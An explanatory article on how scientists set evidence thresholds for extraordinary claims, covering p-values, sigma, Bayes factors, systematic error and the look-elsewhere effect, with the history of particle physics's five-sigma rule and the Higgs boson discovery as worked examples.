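# Standards of evidence for extraordinary claims: faster-than-light neutrinos, precognition and the five-sigma rule

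## What it means to set a bar for evidence

A standard of evidence is a rule or convention about how much support a claim needs before scientists in a field accept it. These standards get the most attention when a result contradicts something scientists already have good reason to believe. In 2011, for example, a group of physicists reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in which people appeared to sense events before they happened. Both results were strong by the usual statistical measures of their fields, but most scientists did not believe them.

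Whether that reaction is prejudice or good sense depends on how much evidence such claims should need. Researchers in each field settle this partly by convention. Particle physicists reserve the word "discovery" for results that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries, while psychologists have mostly used a limit of 1 in 20. Each number is a discovery threshold, the strength of evidence required in a field before a result is called a discovery. A few statistical ideas explain what such a threshold does and where it stops being useful.

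### Null hypotheses, p-values and sigma

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that nothing new is present. In a search for a new particle, the null hypothesis is that the data contain only known processes, which physicists call the background. In an experiment where people guess whether a picture will appear on the left or right of a screen, the null hypothesis is that they guess correctly half the time. Cowan and Lista (2025) explain in *Statistics* that to establish a discovery, a physicist must first reject the null hypothesis.

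The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 66 heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 66 or more heads about 0.09% of the time, so the p-value is 0.0009, or roughly 1 in 1,100. The calculation includes counts above 66 because any exact count is fairly improbable. Even exactly 50 heads, which nobody would find suspicious, comes up in only 8% of such runs.

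Physicists usually restate a p-value as a number of sigma (σ), meaning standard deviations of a normal distribution, or bell curve. This number is the distance in standard deviations from the centre of the curve to the point where the upper tail beyond it has an area equal to the p-value. The formula is Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Z is the number of sigma and Φ gives the area under the curve to the left of a point. Getting 66 heads is a 3.1 sigma result.

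| Sigma | p-value (one-sided) | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 741 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 31,600 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 0.000000001 | 1 billion |

The figures in the table are one-sided, meaning they count only fluctuations in the direction of the expected signal. That suits a particle search, where a signal normally means extra events. When a deviation in either direction would count, the p-value for a given number of sigma doubles. Psychology's usual threshold of 0.05 is two-sided and corresponds to about 1.96 sigma. People often confuse the two conventions. Scientific American's *5 Sigma What's That?* points out that some news outlets gave five sigma as 1 in 1.7 million, which is the two-sided figure. The same article lists a two-sided p-value for three sigma and a one-sided p-value for five.

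Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when researchers reject a true null hypothesis and so announce an effect that does not exist. A false negative occurs when they fail to reject the null hypothesis even though the effect is real. With a fixed amount of data, a field can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a real effect is large enough that an experiment will, on average, register it at five sigma. Results scatter by about one sigma around that average, so a five-sigma threshold misses the effect half the time. A three-sigma threshold would miss it only about 2% of the time, but it would also let through chance fluctuations about 4,700 times as often.

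### How newspapers misread the Higgs result

On 4 July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced at about five sigma a new particle that proved to be the Higgs boson. In a carefully worded statement, one of the teams, CMS (2012), put the probability of "the background alone fluctuating up by this amount or more" at about one in three million.

Most newspapers mistook the p-value for the chance that the result was a fluke. Understanding Uncertainty's *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs*, a blog post from a statistics group at Cambridge, collected examples. The Daily Telegraph said a five-sigma result was 99.99997% likely to be genuine, and Forbes put the chance that the particle was not the Higgs at less than one in a million. The BBC got it right. A few weeks later, when the other team, ATLAS, reached 5.9 sigma, the headline of The Register's *Higgs boson chasers*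 (2012) gave a "1-in-300 MILLION chance we're wrong". Columbia University's *We're looking for a five-sigma effect*, a tutorial for physics students, also treats the p-value as the chance that the null hypothesis is correct.

The mistake is to swap two conditional probabilities. CMS gave the probability of the data if there is no new particle, but the newspapers reported the probability that there is no new particle, given the data. "There's no way to remove the conditional," the ATLAS physicist Kyle Cranmer told Scientific American. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (Lyons, 2014) illustrates how much two such probabilities can differ. The probability that a person is pregnant, given that the person is female, is about 3%, while the probability that a person is female, given that the person is pregnant, is much higher.

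In another example, Lyons imagines 1,000 experiments that each test whether energy is conserved, and supposes that it always is. With a threshold of 5%, about 50 of them will reject energy conservation (Lyons prints 20, which must be a slip). All of these "discoveries" are false, although each has a p-value below 5%. In a field where most of the tested effects were real, the same threshold would produce mostly true discoveries. The p-value alone cannot distinguish these situations, because its calculation leaves out how plausible the effect was to begin with.

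### Bayes' rule and the extraordinary claim

Bayes' rule puts the missing plausibility back in. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the data are taken into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if the null hypothesis is true. With H₁ for the claim, H₀ for the null hypothesis and D for the data, the rule reads:

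P(H₁|D) / P(H₀|D) = P(H₁) / P(H₀) × P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₀)

Suppose experiments on two claims each yield a Bayes factor of 1,000. Experts already considered the first claim plausible, with prior odds of 1 to 10. Multiplying by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The second claim contradicts well-tested theory and has prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, so its posterior odds are 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%. Although the evidence is equally strong in both cases, a reasonable person should accept the first claim and still think the second is almost certainly false. Raising the second claim's odds to 100 to 1 would take a Bayes factor of 100 million.

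Stated precisely, the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that a claim with lower prior odds needs a larger Bayes factor to reach the same posterior odds. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) traces the idea to 1708. It dates the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's version (the more extraordinary a fact, the more it needs strong proofs) to 1810, and the sociologist Marcello Truzzi's "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" to 1975. *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence* (Mullins, 2015) reports that the astronomer Carl Sagan's wording, with "evidence" in place of "proof", appeared in the Washington Post on 16 December 1977.

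"Extraordinary" has to mean improbable given existing knowledge, rather than just strange. Truzzi complained in *On the Extraordinary* that many scientists found Bigfoot harder to believe in than telepathy. An unknown species of ape would not change zoology much, whereas telepathy would overturn much of psychology, and precognition might force physicists to revise their ideas of space and time.

The maxim also doesn't require us to reject every report of an improbable event. A common objection to it is that people believe a newspaper when it prints the winning lottery number, although the odds against that number were a million to one. Bayes' rule shows why this belief is justified. Suppose the paper misprints the number 1% of the time and every wrong number is equally likely. If 475,813 won, the paper prints it with probability 0.99. If another number won, the probability that the paper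 prints 475,813 is about one in 100 million, because it would have to make a misprint that produced exactly that number. The Bayes factor is therefore about 99 million, and the posterior odds that the printed number is correct are 99 to 1. An ordinary newspaper report is very strong evidence here because a misprint could have produced so many other numbers.

The prior odds make the rule awkward to apply. Cowan and Lista note that physicists will not agree on the prior probability of a new phenomenon, which is a reason to report the Bayes factor separately and let readers supply their own priors. A sufficiently low prior can also make a claim practically impossible to establish. *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, a critique of Bem's work by Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, purely for illustration, and showed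 that evidence with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise it only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹. Anyone who really held that prior would need a Bayes factor of 10²² to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of precognition. Truzzi had already described parapsychologists who suspected that nothing would ever convince their critics. A sceptic who appeals to the maxim should be able to name a Bayes factor that would be enough.

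A Bayes factor also depends on what the claim predicts, so no fixed table converts p-values into Bayes factors. Getting 66 heads in 100 tosses is about 180 times more probable with a coin that lands heads 66% of the time than with a fair one, but only 1.9 times more probable with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The p-value is 0.0009 in both comparisons. When a claim leaves the size of the effect open, the analyst has to assume a spread of possible sizes, called an effect-size prior. Critics and defenders of Bem's experiments disagreed about which prior to use.

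### Statistical and systematic error

Measurements can go wrong for reasons other than chance, so physicists distinguish statistical error from systematic error. Statistical error comes from the limited amount of data. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations (*VERaiPHY*, 2026), so four times the data halves it. Systematic error comes from the instrument, the calibration or the model, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (2023) gives the example of a miscalibrated device, which shifts every repetition of the experiment in the same direction, so the spread of the results may not reveal the error.

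A bathroom scale shows how a constant error can produce a high sigma value. Suppose the scale reads 1 kg too heavy and its readings also scatter at random by 0.5 kg. Someone whose weight has not changed appears to have gained 1 kg, a two-sigma effect. After 25 weighings, the statistical error of the average is 0.1 kg and the apparent gain is a ten-sigma effect. After 100 weighings, it is a twenty-sigma effect. The p-value is then tiny and correctly rules out random scatter as the explanation, even though the person's weight is still the same.

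Particle physicists report statistical and systematic uncertainties separately, in that order, after the measured value. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that this lets readers judge whether running the experiment longer would help or whether the result is already "systematics limited". Systematic uncertainties usually shrink somewhat as data accumulate, partly because analysts can adjust their selection of data to trade one kind of uncertainty against the other, but they often shrink more slowly than statistical ones.

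An error bar includes only the sources of error that somebody has thought of. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) separates systematic uncertainties, such as a calibration that is good to 2%, from plain mistakes. The possibility of a mistake limits the Bayes factor, which matters a great deal for extraordinary claims. Suppose that one experiment in a hundred of a certain type has a hidden fault that would produce the reported signal as reliably as a real effect would. Then the data can be at most 100 times more probable under the claim than under the null hypothesis, however many sigma the result reaches. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would reach 1 to 10,000 at best. Running the same experiment for longer would not raise this limit, but a second experiment with different equipment, and so different possible faults, could contribute another factor of 100.

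Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation) applies the same reasoning to human witnesses, who may deceive or may themselves "have been deceived". Laplace argued that both explanations of the testimony become more probable as the event becomes less probable.

### Chance, many looks and mistakes

A high threshold can protect a field against false claims that come from chance, from many looks at the data, and from mistakes, though not equally well. In the simplest case, where the background model is right and the experimenters make a single test, chance alone produces a five-sigma result once in 3.5 million times.

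Experimenters seldom run only one test. A Scientific American article gives the example of a thousand people who each toss a coin 100 times. The chance that any one person gets 66 or more heads is about 1 in 1,100 (the article puts it at just under 1%, ten times too high), but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is 59%. A physicist who scans a wide range of masses for a peak, or a psychologist who compares many subgroups, is also running many tests and so is more likely to get a striking result by chance. Researchers can correct the p-value if they can count the tests. When they can't, a high threshold leaves a margin. A thousand independent tests at five sigma produce a false alarm only about once in 3,500 such searches, whereas at three sigma at least one false alarm is more likely than not.

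A high threshold gives what *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls "crude" protection against mistakes. It helps when experimenters have identified the right sources of error but underestimated their size. Lyons observes that if systematic errors dominate an analysis and are twice as large as estimated, an apparent six-sigma discovery is only a three-sigma effect. A high threshold leaves some room for such underestimates. It doesn't help when the source of error has been missed, as with the bathroom scale, where a hundred weighings would pass a threshold of five sigma or fifteen.

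## Where the five-sigma rule came from and how it is applied

Particle physicists began asking for five sigma in the 1960s, when they were searching so many graphs for new particles that chance alone was bound to produce some convincing false signals.

### Bump hunting in the 1960s

Physicists had to find many particles indirectly because the particles decay too quickly to leave a track in a detector. They photographed collisions in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and measured the energy and momentum of the particles that came out. If two or three of these came from the decay of a short-lived particle, their combined energy and momentum give its mass. Physicists calculated this mass for many combinations of outgoing particles, plotted the results as a histogram and looked for a bump. A real particle makes a bump at its mass, but random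 scatter in the data also makes bumps.

The Berkeley physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how many. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, was reviewing claims about "far-out" mesons, which could not consist of one quark and one antiquark. Physicists worldwide were measuring about 2 million collisions a year, which gave about 35 million mass combinations. A typical histogram had 2,500 entries, so they were plotting roughly 15,000 histograms a year. Each had about 40 bins, and a bump could be one, two or more bins wide and start almost anywhere. Rosenfeld guessed that each histogram offered between 10 and 100 chances for a deceptive bump. The low figure gives 150,000 chances a year, which Rosenfeld stated cautiously as at least 100,000 "potential bumps". Multiplying by the one-sided p-values gives the number of flukes to expect:

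| Size of fluke | Chance per potential bump | With 100,000 a year | With 150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 741 | 135 a year | 200 a year |
| 4σ | 1 in 31,600 | 3 a year | 5 a year |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 35 years | 1 in 23 years |

Rosenfeld concluded that the field should expect several 4σ flukes and hundreds of 3σ flukes every year, enough to explain the published claims of far-out mesons. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) extends his calculation to give the figure of one 5σ fluke in 35 years. That figure depends heavily on Rosenfeld's guess that each histogram offers 10 chances for a fluke. With 100 chances, a 5σ fluke would turn up every two or three years. The number of collisions measured in the United States was also doubling every two years.

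Physicists made the problem worse when they saw a hint of a peak and tried various selections of the data to bring it out. Rosenfeld warned that, with only "a little enthusiasm", this could easily turn a 2σ or 3σ fluctuation into a "4σ" or "5σ" one.

Even searches for a single particle could produce repeated false claims. Several groups had reported the kappa, which would decay into a K meson and a pi meson. Rosenfeld estimated that physicists plotted about 400 histograms a year in which it might appear, so he expected about one 3σ fluke a year at the right mass (or one every two years by the table's odds). New claims for the kappa were appearing at about that rate. Every attempt to confirm one failed, but the physicists who tried often reported a kappa in some other reaction, and Rosenfeld compared it to flying saucers.

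Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for "nearly 5σ" before trying to explain a bump, although he gives the figure as more than 4σ earlier in the same paper. He thought experimenters, who might have spent a year and a million dollars on their result, should publish it anyway, but should realise that a bump below about 5σ "constitutes only a call for a repeat of the experiment". The significance of a real effect should grow with the square root of the amount of data, so a real 3σ peak should reach about 4.2σ when the data double. With the same doubling, a 3σ fluke should fall to about 2.1σ on average.

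### Hiding the real histogram among fakes

Gerry Lynch, a colleague of Rosenfeld's, wrote a computer program called GAME that tested how well physicists could judge peaks in data. When someone reported a 4σ peak, Lynch's colleagues drew a smooth curve through the data, as if the peak were only a fluctuation. GAME generated 100 random histograms from that curve and printed them with the real one placed at random among them. Lynch's colleagues then asked physicists in nearby offices to pick the most surprising histogram, and the physicists often picked a simulated one. Grosso and colleagues retell the physicist Luis Alvarez's story of the first game, in which the experimenter judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

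GAME worked because it compared whole histograms. The experimenter had calculated the probability of a chance peak at the place where the real one appeared, but a fake histogram could have its peak anywhere. If the real histogram is no more striking than the best of 100 fakes, chance produces one that striking in roughly one histogram in a hundred.

In *Extraordinary Claims*, a seminar for physicists, Dorigo (2016) used simulated histograms of 1,000 entries in 40 bins. In one of them, two neighbouring bins held 80 entries where 50 were expected, a 3.9σ excess with a p-value of about 1 in 18,000. But each histogram had 39 pairs of neighbouring bins and each set had 100 histograms, so about one set in five should contain an excess that large by chance.

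### From advice to convention

Rosenfeld's advice did not become a rule until the 1990s. By the 1970s physicists often knew from theory where to look, and Dorigo found that they announced several major discoveries without quoting a significance. In 1983 a team at CERN claimed to have discovered the W boson based on six events. Almost nothing else could have produced such events, and the measured mass of 81 ± 5 GeV agreed with the predicted 82 ± 2 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is slightly more than the mass of a proton).

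Physicists who were still searching for peaks in their data learned to be careful. In 1976 a group reported a peak near 6 GeV and calculated that chance would produce such a cluster somewhere in its search range less than 2% of the time, but the peak was not real. When the same group saw a 3σ peak at 9.5 GeV later that year, it collected more data until the peak was far above 5σ before announcing the particle now called the upsilon.

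According to Dorigo, the top quark was the first particle physicists discovered by deliberately applying the five-sigma criterion. In 1994 the CDF team at Fermilab claimed only "evidence" for it. A year later, with about three times as much data, CDF and a rival team each reached 5σ and claimed discovery. The rule then gradually became standard.

### Local and global significance

Rosenfeld had to correct for many looks by raising the threshold for everyone, but physicists can now calculate a correction for a single search. Searching in many places raises the chance of finding a striking fluctuation, which is called the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value is the probability that chance would produce an excess at least this large at the spot where it appeared, and the global p-value is the probability that chance would produce one anywhere in the search. The trial factor is the global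 p-value divided by the local one.

In *Five sigma revisited*, Lyons (2023) gives an example from archaeology. An archaeologist noticed that a line through two of the stones at Stonehenge pointed at an ancient monument in France, and calculated that this was very unlikely to happen by chance. But Stonehenge has many pairs of stones and the world has many ancient monuments, so the probability that some pair points at some monument is above 50%.

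In a search for a particle of unknown mass, physicists fit the data twice at each possible mass m, once with background alone and once with background plus a signal at m. They calculate a number q(m) that measures how much the signal improves the fit. In the simplest case q is the square of the local significance, so a 5σ excess has q = 25. A plot of q against mass is a wavy line whose highest peak marks the most significant excess.

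The obvious way to get the global p-value is to simulate many experiments that contain only background and count how often q rises that high anywhere. For a 5σ peak this takes about 10 million simulations. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a way to estimate the global p-value with about 100.

Their method is to count upcrossings, the points where the line rises through a chosen level. A line can only have a peak above 25 if it starts above 25 or crosses that level on the way up. The probability of such a peak is therefore no greater than the probability of starting above 25 plus the average number of upcrossings. Upcrossings of a high level are too rare to count in a small number of simulations, but nearly every simulation has several upcrossings of a low level such as 0.5. The statistician R. B. Davies had already worked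 out how quickly their average number falls as the level rises. Gross and Vitells therefore count at the low level and extrapolate:

global p-value ≤ local p-value + N₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

Here c is the height of the observed peak, c₀ is the low level and N₀ is the average number of upcrossings of c₀. In Gross and Vitells's example, 100 simulations gave N₀ = 4.34 at c₀ = 0.5. For a 5σ peak, the local p-value is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ (counting deficits as well as excesses) and the formula gives a global p-value of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The trial factor is about 37, and the global significance is about 4.25σ.

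For a 3σ peak in the same search, the trial factor is only about 24. A stronger excess has a more precisely measured mass, so the same range contains more distinguishable masses at which it could have appeared. A common rule of thumb estimates the trial factor as the mass range divided by the width of the expected bump. Grosso and colleagues find that this estimate is about right at 3σ but a third too low at 5σ.

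Bayes' rule leads to much the same penalty. Someone who believes in a new particle but doesn't know its mass must spread that belief over the whole range of possible masses, so only a small part of it lies near the observed peak. Grosso and colleagues show that, if the signal strength is taken as known, the Bayes factor for a peak of Z sigma is roughly e^(Z²/2) divided by a number close to the trial factor. At 5σ, e^(Z²/2) is about 270,000. Dividing by 100 for the trial factor leaves a Bayes factor of about 2,700, which is too small to make a claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 believable.

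### The Higgs boson in 2011 and 2012

The Standard Model, the established theory of particles, predicted how the Higgs boson would behave but not its mass, so ATLAS and CMS had to search a wide range of masses. In December 2011 both teams reported hints of the particle. *The Higgs Boson in the Standard Model* (2012) gives the published local significance from that year's data as 2.9σ at 126 GeV for ATLAS and 3.1σ at 124 GeV for CMS. Chance would produce 2.9σ at a mass chosen in advance only about once in 540 tries. But over the full range from 110 to 600 GeV, the global significance for ATLAS was only about 1σ, which chance would produce about one time in six.

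The teams waited for more data. By the July 2012 announcement, each had reached a local 5σ by combining its two most sensitive types of decay. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, the figure for CMS fell to 4.9σ when the team added other decays as planned, which shows how little the exact number mattered.

The 5.9σ that ATLAS reached a few weeks later was also a local figure, with a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012), the team's discovery paper, gives 6.0σ before allowing for uncertainty in the energy measurements. The global p-value over the range from 110 to 600 GeV was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1σ, so the trial factor was about 100. In *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), CMS reports a local significance of 5.0σ, below the 5.8σ the team expected from a Higgs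 boson of that mass.

| Result | Local | Range searched (GeV) | Global | Trial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2011 data | 2.9σ | 110–600 | about 1σ | roughly 80 |
| CMS, 2011 data | 3.1σ | 110–600 | about 1.5σ | roughly 70 |
| ATLAS, discovery paper | 5.9σ | 110–600 | 5.1σ | 100 |
| ATLAS, discovery paper | 5.9σ | 110–150 | 5.3σ | about 30 |
| CMS, discovery paper | 5.0σ | 110–145 | 4.5σ | 12 |

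The global significances leave out some of the best evidence. In the 2012 data alone, ATLAS found a 4.9σ excess at 126.5 GeV. This was very close to the previous year's hint, so physicists already knew where to look and the excess needed little correction. CMS, using a different detector, found its peak within about 1 GeV of the same mass. *Standard Model Higgs Boson Searches through the 125 GeV Boson Discovery* (2012) reports that both teams also had local excesses above 3σ in each of two types of decay. Together, these results were much stronger evidence than five sigma from one experiment would have been.

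### Why ruling out a particle takes less evidence

ATLAS also ruled out a Standard Model Higgs boson with a mass from 111 to 122 GeV or from 131 to 559 GeV. The team needed only 95% confidence for these exclusions, or about 1.6σ. At that level, if the particle did have one of these masses, physicists would wrongly exclude that mass at most 5% of the time.

The look-elsewhere effect explains part of the difference. When physicists search for a new particle, each extra mass they test adds a chance that an upward fluctuation in the background will look like a discovery. A false exclusion, however, can happen only at the particle's true mass. If there is one Higgs boson, the chance of wrongly excluding it stays at 5% whether they test one mass or 500, so an exclusion needs no trial factor, the correction for the number of masses tested.

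The two mistakes also have different consequences. Grosso and colleagues argue that a false discovery leads physicists to reorganise their theories and experiments around a particle that doesn't exist, whereas after a false exclusion, another team, or the same team with more data, will find the particle later. This argument is convincing at a collider that keeps running, because each new batch of data covers the excluded masses again, but it would be weaker in a field where nobody goes back to check.

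### What counts as "elsewhere"

A trial factor corrects only for the places someone has decided to count. Lyons points out that a graduate student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the Director-General of CERN might count every analysis of the laboratory's data. A 3σ excess may look exciting to the student, but the Director-General should expect such excesses regularly.

Even within one analysis, the range of masses to count is debatable. Experiments at LEP, an earlier CERN collider, had excluded a Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence, so physicists could have started counting there, which would have given a smaller trial factor. Grosso and colleagues think the lower masses should be included. If a 5σ peak had appeared at 112 GeV, most physicists would have wanted to call it a discovery despite the earlier exclusion.

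Physicists can still calculate the correction for some very broad searches. The CDF team sorted its collisions into 399 types and scanned 5,036 mass distributions for anything unusual. In searches like this, physicists run the entire scan on simulated background and count how often any distribution shows a bump as large as the one in the real data. Nobody makes a formal correction for all the analyses at a laboratory, so the high threshold has to compensate for that.

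Each time a team rechecks its data as they accumulate, it also has another chance of seeing a fluke. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect and consider it small at 5σ, because the largest significance produced by chance rises extremely slowly as data accumulate.

Machine learning makes "elsewhere" much harder to define. In an ordinary bump hunt, physicists fix the shape of the signal in advance and vary only its position. They can do much the same with machine learning by training a model on simulated examples of a particular signal before applying it to the real data. But in some searches for any departure from the Standard Model, physicists train the model on the same data they are testing. Such a model can fit a chance fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data. The number of places searched then depends on the model's flexibility, which physicists usually cannot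 set or measure directly.

Gross and Vitells's shortcut fails here because it relies on a known mathematical form for q, which these models generally don't follow. Physicists can simulate background instead, but a 5σ result needs about 10 million simulations, and they have to retrain the model for each one. They can also limit the model's flexibility, or train it on one part of the data and test it on another. A less flexible model may miss a signal with fine detail, and splitting the data leaves less of it for the test.

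### A proposal to use global significance

Physicists usually apply the five-sigma threshold to local significance, as they did for the Higgs boson. Grosso and colleagues recommend applying it to global significance instead. Trial factors of several hundred are common within a single analysis, so a local significance of 5σ may be only 3σ to 4σ globally. They also want every team to publish the global figure and state what it searched and why. They offer these recommendations as starting points for discussion.

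Lyons, one of the three authors, had described the case for the local figure in 2023. "Elsewhere" has no unique definition, and the trial factor for a machine-learning search is hard to estimate. The new proposal addresses the first difficulty by correcting only for the analysis being reported and leaving the 5σ margin to cover everything else. A team could still raise its significance slightly by defining its search narrowly. Near 5σ, cutting the trial factor tenfold adds about half a sigma, and ATLAS gained 0.2σ by counting masses up to 150 GeV instead of 600 GeV.

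The change would still have affected the Higgs discovery. ATLAS, with a global significance of 5.1σ, would have passed. CMS, with a global significance of 4.5σ, would have fallen short on its own, even though both teams had found the same particle. It would have needed a local significance of about 5.5σ to pass.

For machine-learning searches that look for anything unusual, the proposal has two steps. A team would first flag any anomaly that reaches a global significance of 3σ. Physicists would then test a specific explanation on fresh data, again requiring a global 5σ to claim a discovery. The lower threshold also makes the false-alarm rate feasible to measure, because background alone reaches 3σ about once in 741 simulations, so several thousand retrainings are enough. If a team tries several machine-learning methods on the same data, it should run all of them on the same simulations and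 report one global p-value, since choosing the most striking result raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking in many places does.

Screening can tolerate some false alarms because each one leads only to a follow-up study. In a simulated search of 50 types of collision, 10 of which contained a signal, Grosso and colleagues compared a correction that limits the chance of any false alarm with one that limits the proportion of false alarms among the types selected. The search found an average of 3.4 of the 10 signals with the first correction and 4.9 with the second, and about 4% of the types selected with the second were false alarms.

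Grosso and colleagues would also lower the threshold to a global 3.5σ for confirming processes that the Standard Model already predicts, such as the production of Higgs boson pairs. These searches usually have no look-elsewhere effect, and physicists would be more surprised if the process did not occur than if it did. Both considerations also figure in Lyons's earlier table of thresholds, which sets different standards for different kinds of search.

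## Why one threshold does not suit every claim in physics

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, had already gone much further than the 2026 proposal, suggesting thresholds from 3σ to more than 8σ depending on the claim.

Physicists usually defend the 5σ rule on four grounds: many 3σ and 4σ effects have vanished as data accumulated, searches cover many places, systematic errors are hard to estimate, and some claims are implausible to begin with. Lyons pointed out that the last three vary enormously between experiments, so they are also reasons against a single threshold. He thought even the first should be checked by comparing how often 4σ and 5σ claims prove false.

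### Lyons's scale

Lyons graded fourteen searches by how surprising a discovery would be, how much impact it would have, how large the look-elsewhere effect was and how much systematic errors mattered. Six of them show the range:

| Claim | Surprise | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | No | No | 3σ |
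| Muon's magnetism differs from theory | Yes | High | No | Yes | 4σ |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Unknown mass | Medium | 5σ |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7σ |
| Supersymmetry | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7σ |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | No | Yes | More than 8σ |

By the time physicists looked for single top quarks, they had already found top quarks produced in pairs and knew their mass. The Standard Model predicted that top quarks would also appear singly, and their absence would have been very surprising. Supersymmetry, by contrast, predicts an undiscovered partner for every known particle. Physicists therefore have many particles to look for, each with many possible masses and ways of decaying, and a discovery would roughly double the number of basic particles.

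The look-elsewhere effect accounts for some of the largest differences between thresholds. Physicists expected gravitational waves to exist, but a wave could arrive at any time, with a wide range of frequencies and durations, whereas an experiment on the muon's magnetism measures essentially one number. Lyons thought it "illogical" to penalise the muon experiment because other experiments search in many places. Moving from 4σ to 7σ reduces the p-value by a factor of about 25 million, which can offset a very large trial factor.

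Lyons says he chose the thresholds after "some attempt to correct" for the look-elsewhere effect, which leaves it unclear whether they apply to local or global significance. The 7σ threshold for gravitational waves makes sense only as a local figure, because an effect that everyone expected would hardly need 7σ once a team had corrected for all the times and frequencies it searched. Lyons meant the numbers to start a discussion and did not derive them from a formula.

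### The subconscious Bayes factor

Particle physicists usually report p-values and don't calculate the probability that a new theory is true. Lyons thinks they weigh that probability anyway when they decide whether to believe a result, and he calls this the "subconscious Bayes factor". Despite the name, they subconsciously supply mainly the prior odds.

A rough calculation shows how much the threshold should rise for more surprising claims. Suppose physicists want posterior odds of 100 to 1. If an effect appears exactly where theory predicts and with the predicted strength, the Bayes factor at Z sigma is about e^(Z²/2). They then need 3.0σ if the prior odds are even, 6.1σ if they are 1 to a million, and 8.0σ if they are 1 to a trillion. A trial factor of 100 raises the 3.0σ to 4.3σ. Lyons's numbers are therefore about the right size, at least when chance is the only other explanation.

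The main worry about a claim of faster-than-light neutrinos is systematic error, not chance. Lyons says that physicists would tend to suspect an undiscovered systematic error, and that possibility limits the Bayes factor however many sigma the result reaches. Dorigo wrote in *A Useful Approximation for the Tail of a Gaussian* (Science 2.0) that even 6σ would not be enough for this claim. But no higher number of sigma from the same apparatus would be enough either, and a threshold of "more than 8σ" makes the problem look like one that more data could solve.

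### When the error bars are wrong

Systematic errors are another reason that two results with the same number of sigma can differ in strength. When systematic errors dominate an analysis, underestimating them by a factor of two makes a 2.5σ result look like 5σ. Lyons calculates that correcting this mistake raises the p-value about 20,000-fold, to 1 in 160. If systematic and statistical errors are equal in size, the correction lowers 5σ to 3.2σ, and if statistical error dominates, it barely changes the result.

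Lyons would rather deal with this problem in the analyses that have it than raise the threshold for everyone. He passes on the physicist Robert Cousins's suggestion to work out how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring the result down to 5σ, then judge whether errors that large are plausible. An 8σ result in which systematic errors dominate would fall to 5σ if those errors were 1.6 times as large as the team thought.

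In posts on the science blogging site Science 2.0, Dorigo gave an example in which the estimate is much less accurate. A team expects 3 background events, with an uncertainty of 20%, and observes 17. The p-value is 0.00000025, just beyond 5σ. But the team based the 20% on how well similar calculations had worked in the past, and this process is different. If the true uncertainty is 200%, the p-value is 0.025. Dorigo based the example loosely on a mistaken 1984 claim to have found the top quark. He also warned that a second experiment might well have "confirmed" that claim, because its physicists would have used the same inaccurate theory to predict their background. Replication with different equipment therefore gives less protection against error when both teams rely on the same calculation.

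### The same sigma with more data

Even when the error bars are right, the meaning of 5σ depends on how much data the experiment has collected. Lyons gives the example of an experiment that counts events. In the first run, background alone should produce 1 event on average, and background plus signal should produce 10. A second run lasts ten times as long, so the expected counts rise to 10 and 100.

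| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from background alone | 1 | 10 |
| Expected if the signal is real | 10 | 100 |
| Observed | 10 | 31 |
| p-value | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ (5.2σ) | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ (5.3σ) |
| Bayes factor | 1.2 million for the signal | 120 million for background alone |

For two exact predictions like these, the Bayes factor in favour of the signal is

(μ₁/μ₀)ⁿ × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₀))

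where μ₀ and μ₁ are the numbers expected without and with the signal, and n is the number observed. The first data set gives 10¹⁰ × e⁻⁹, or about 1.2 million. The second gives 10³¹ × e⁻⁹⁰, or about 1 in 120 million. Background alone would very rarely produce 31 events, but a signal that should bring the total to 100 would produce so few even more rarely. The count would have to reach 40, about 7σ above the background, before it favoured the signal.

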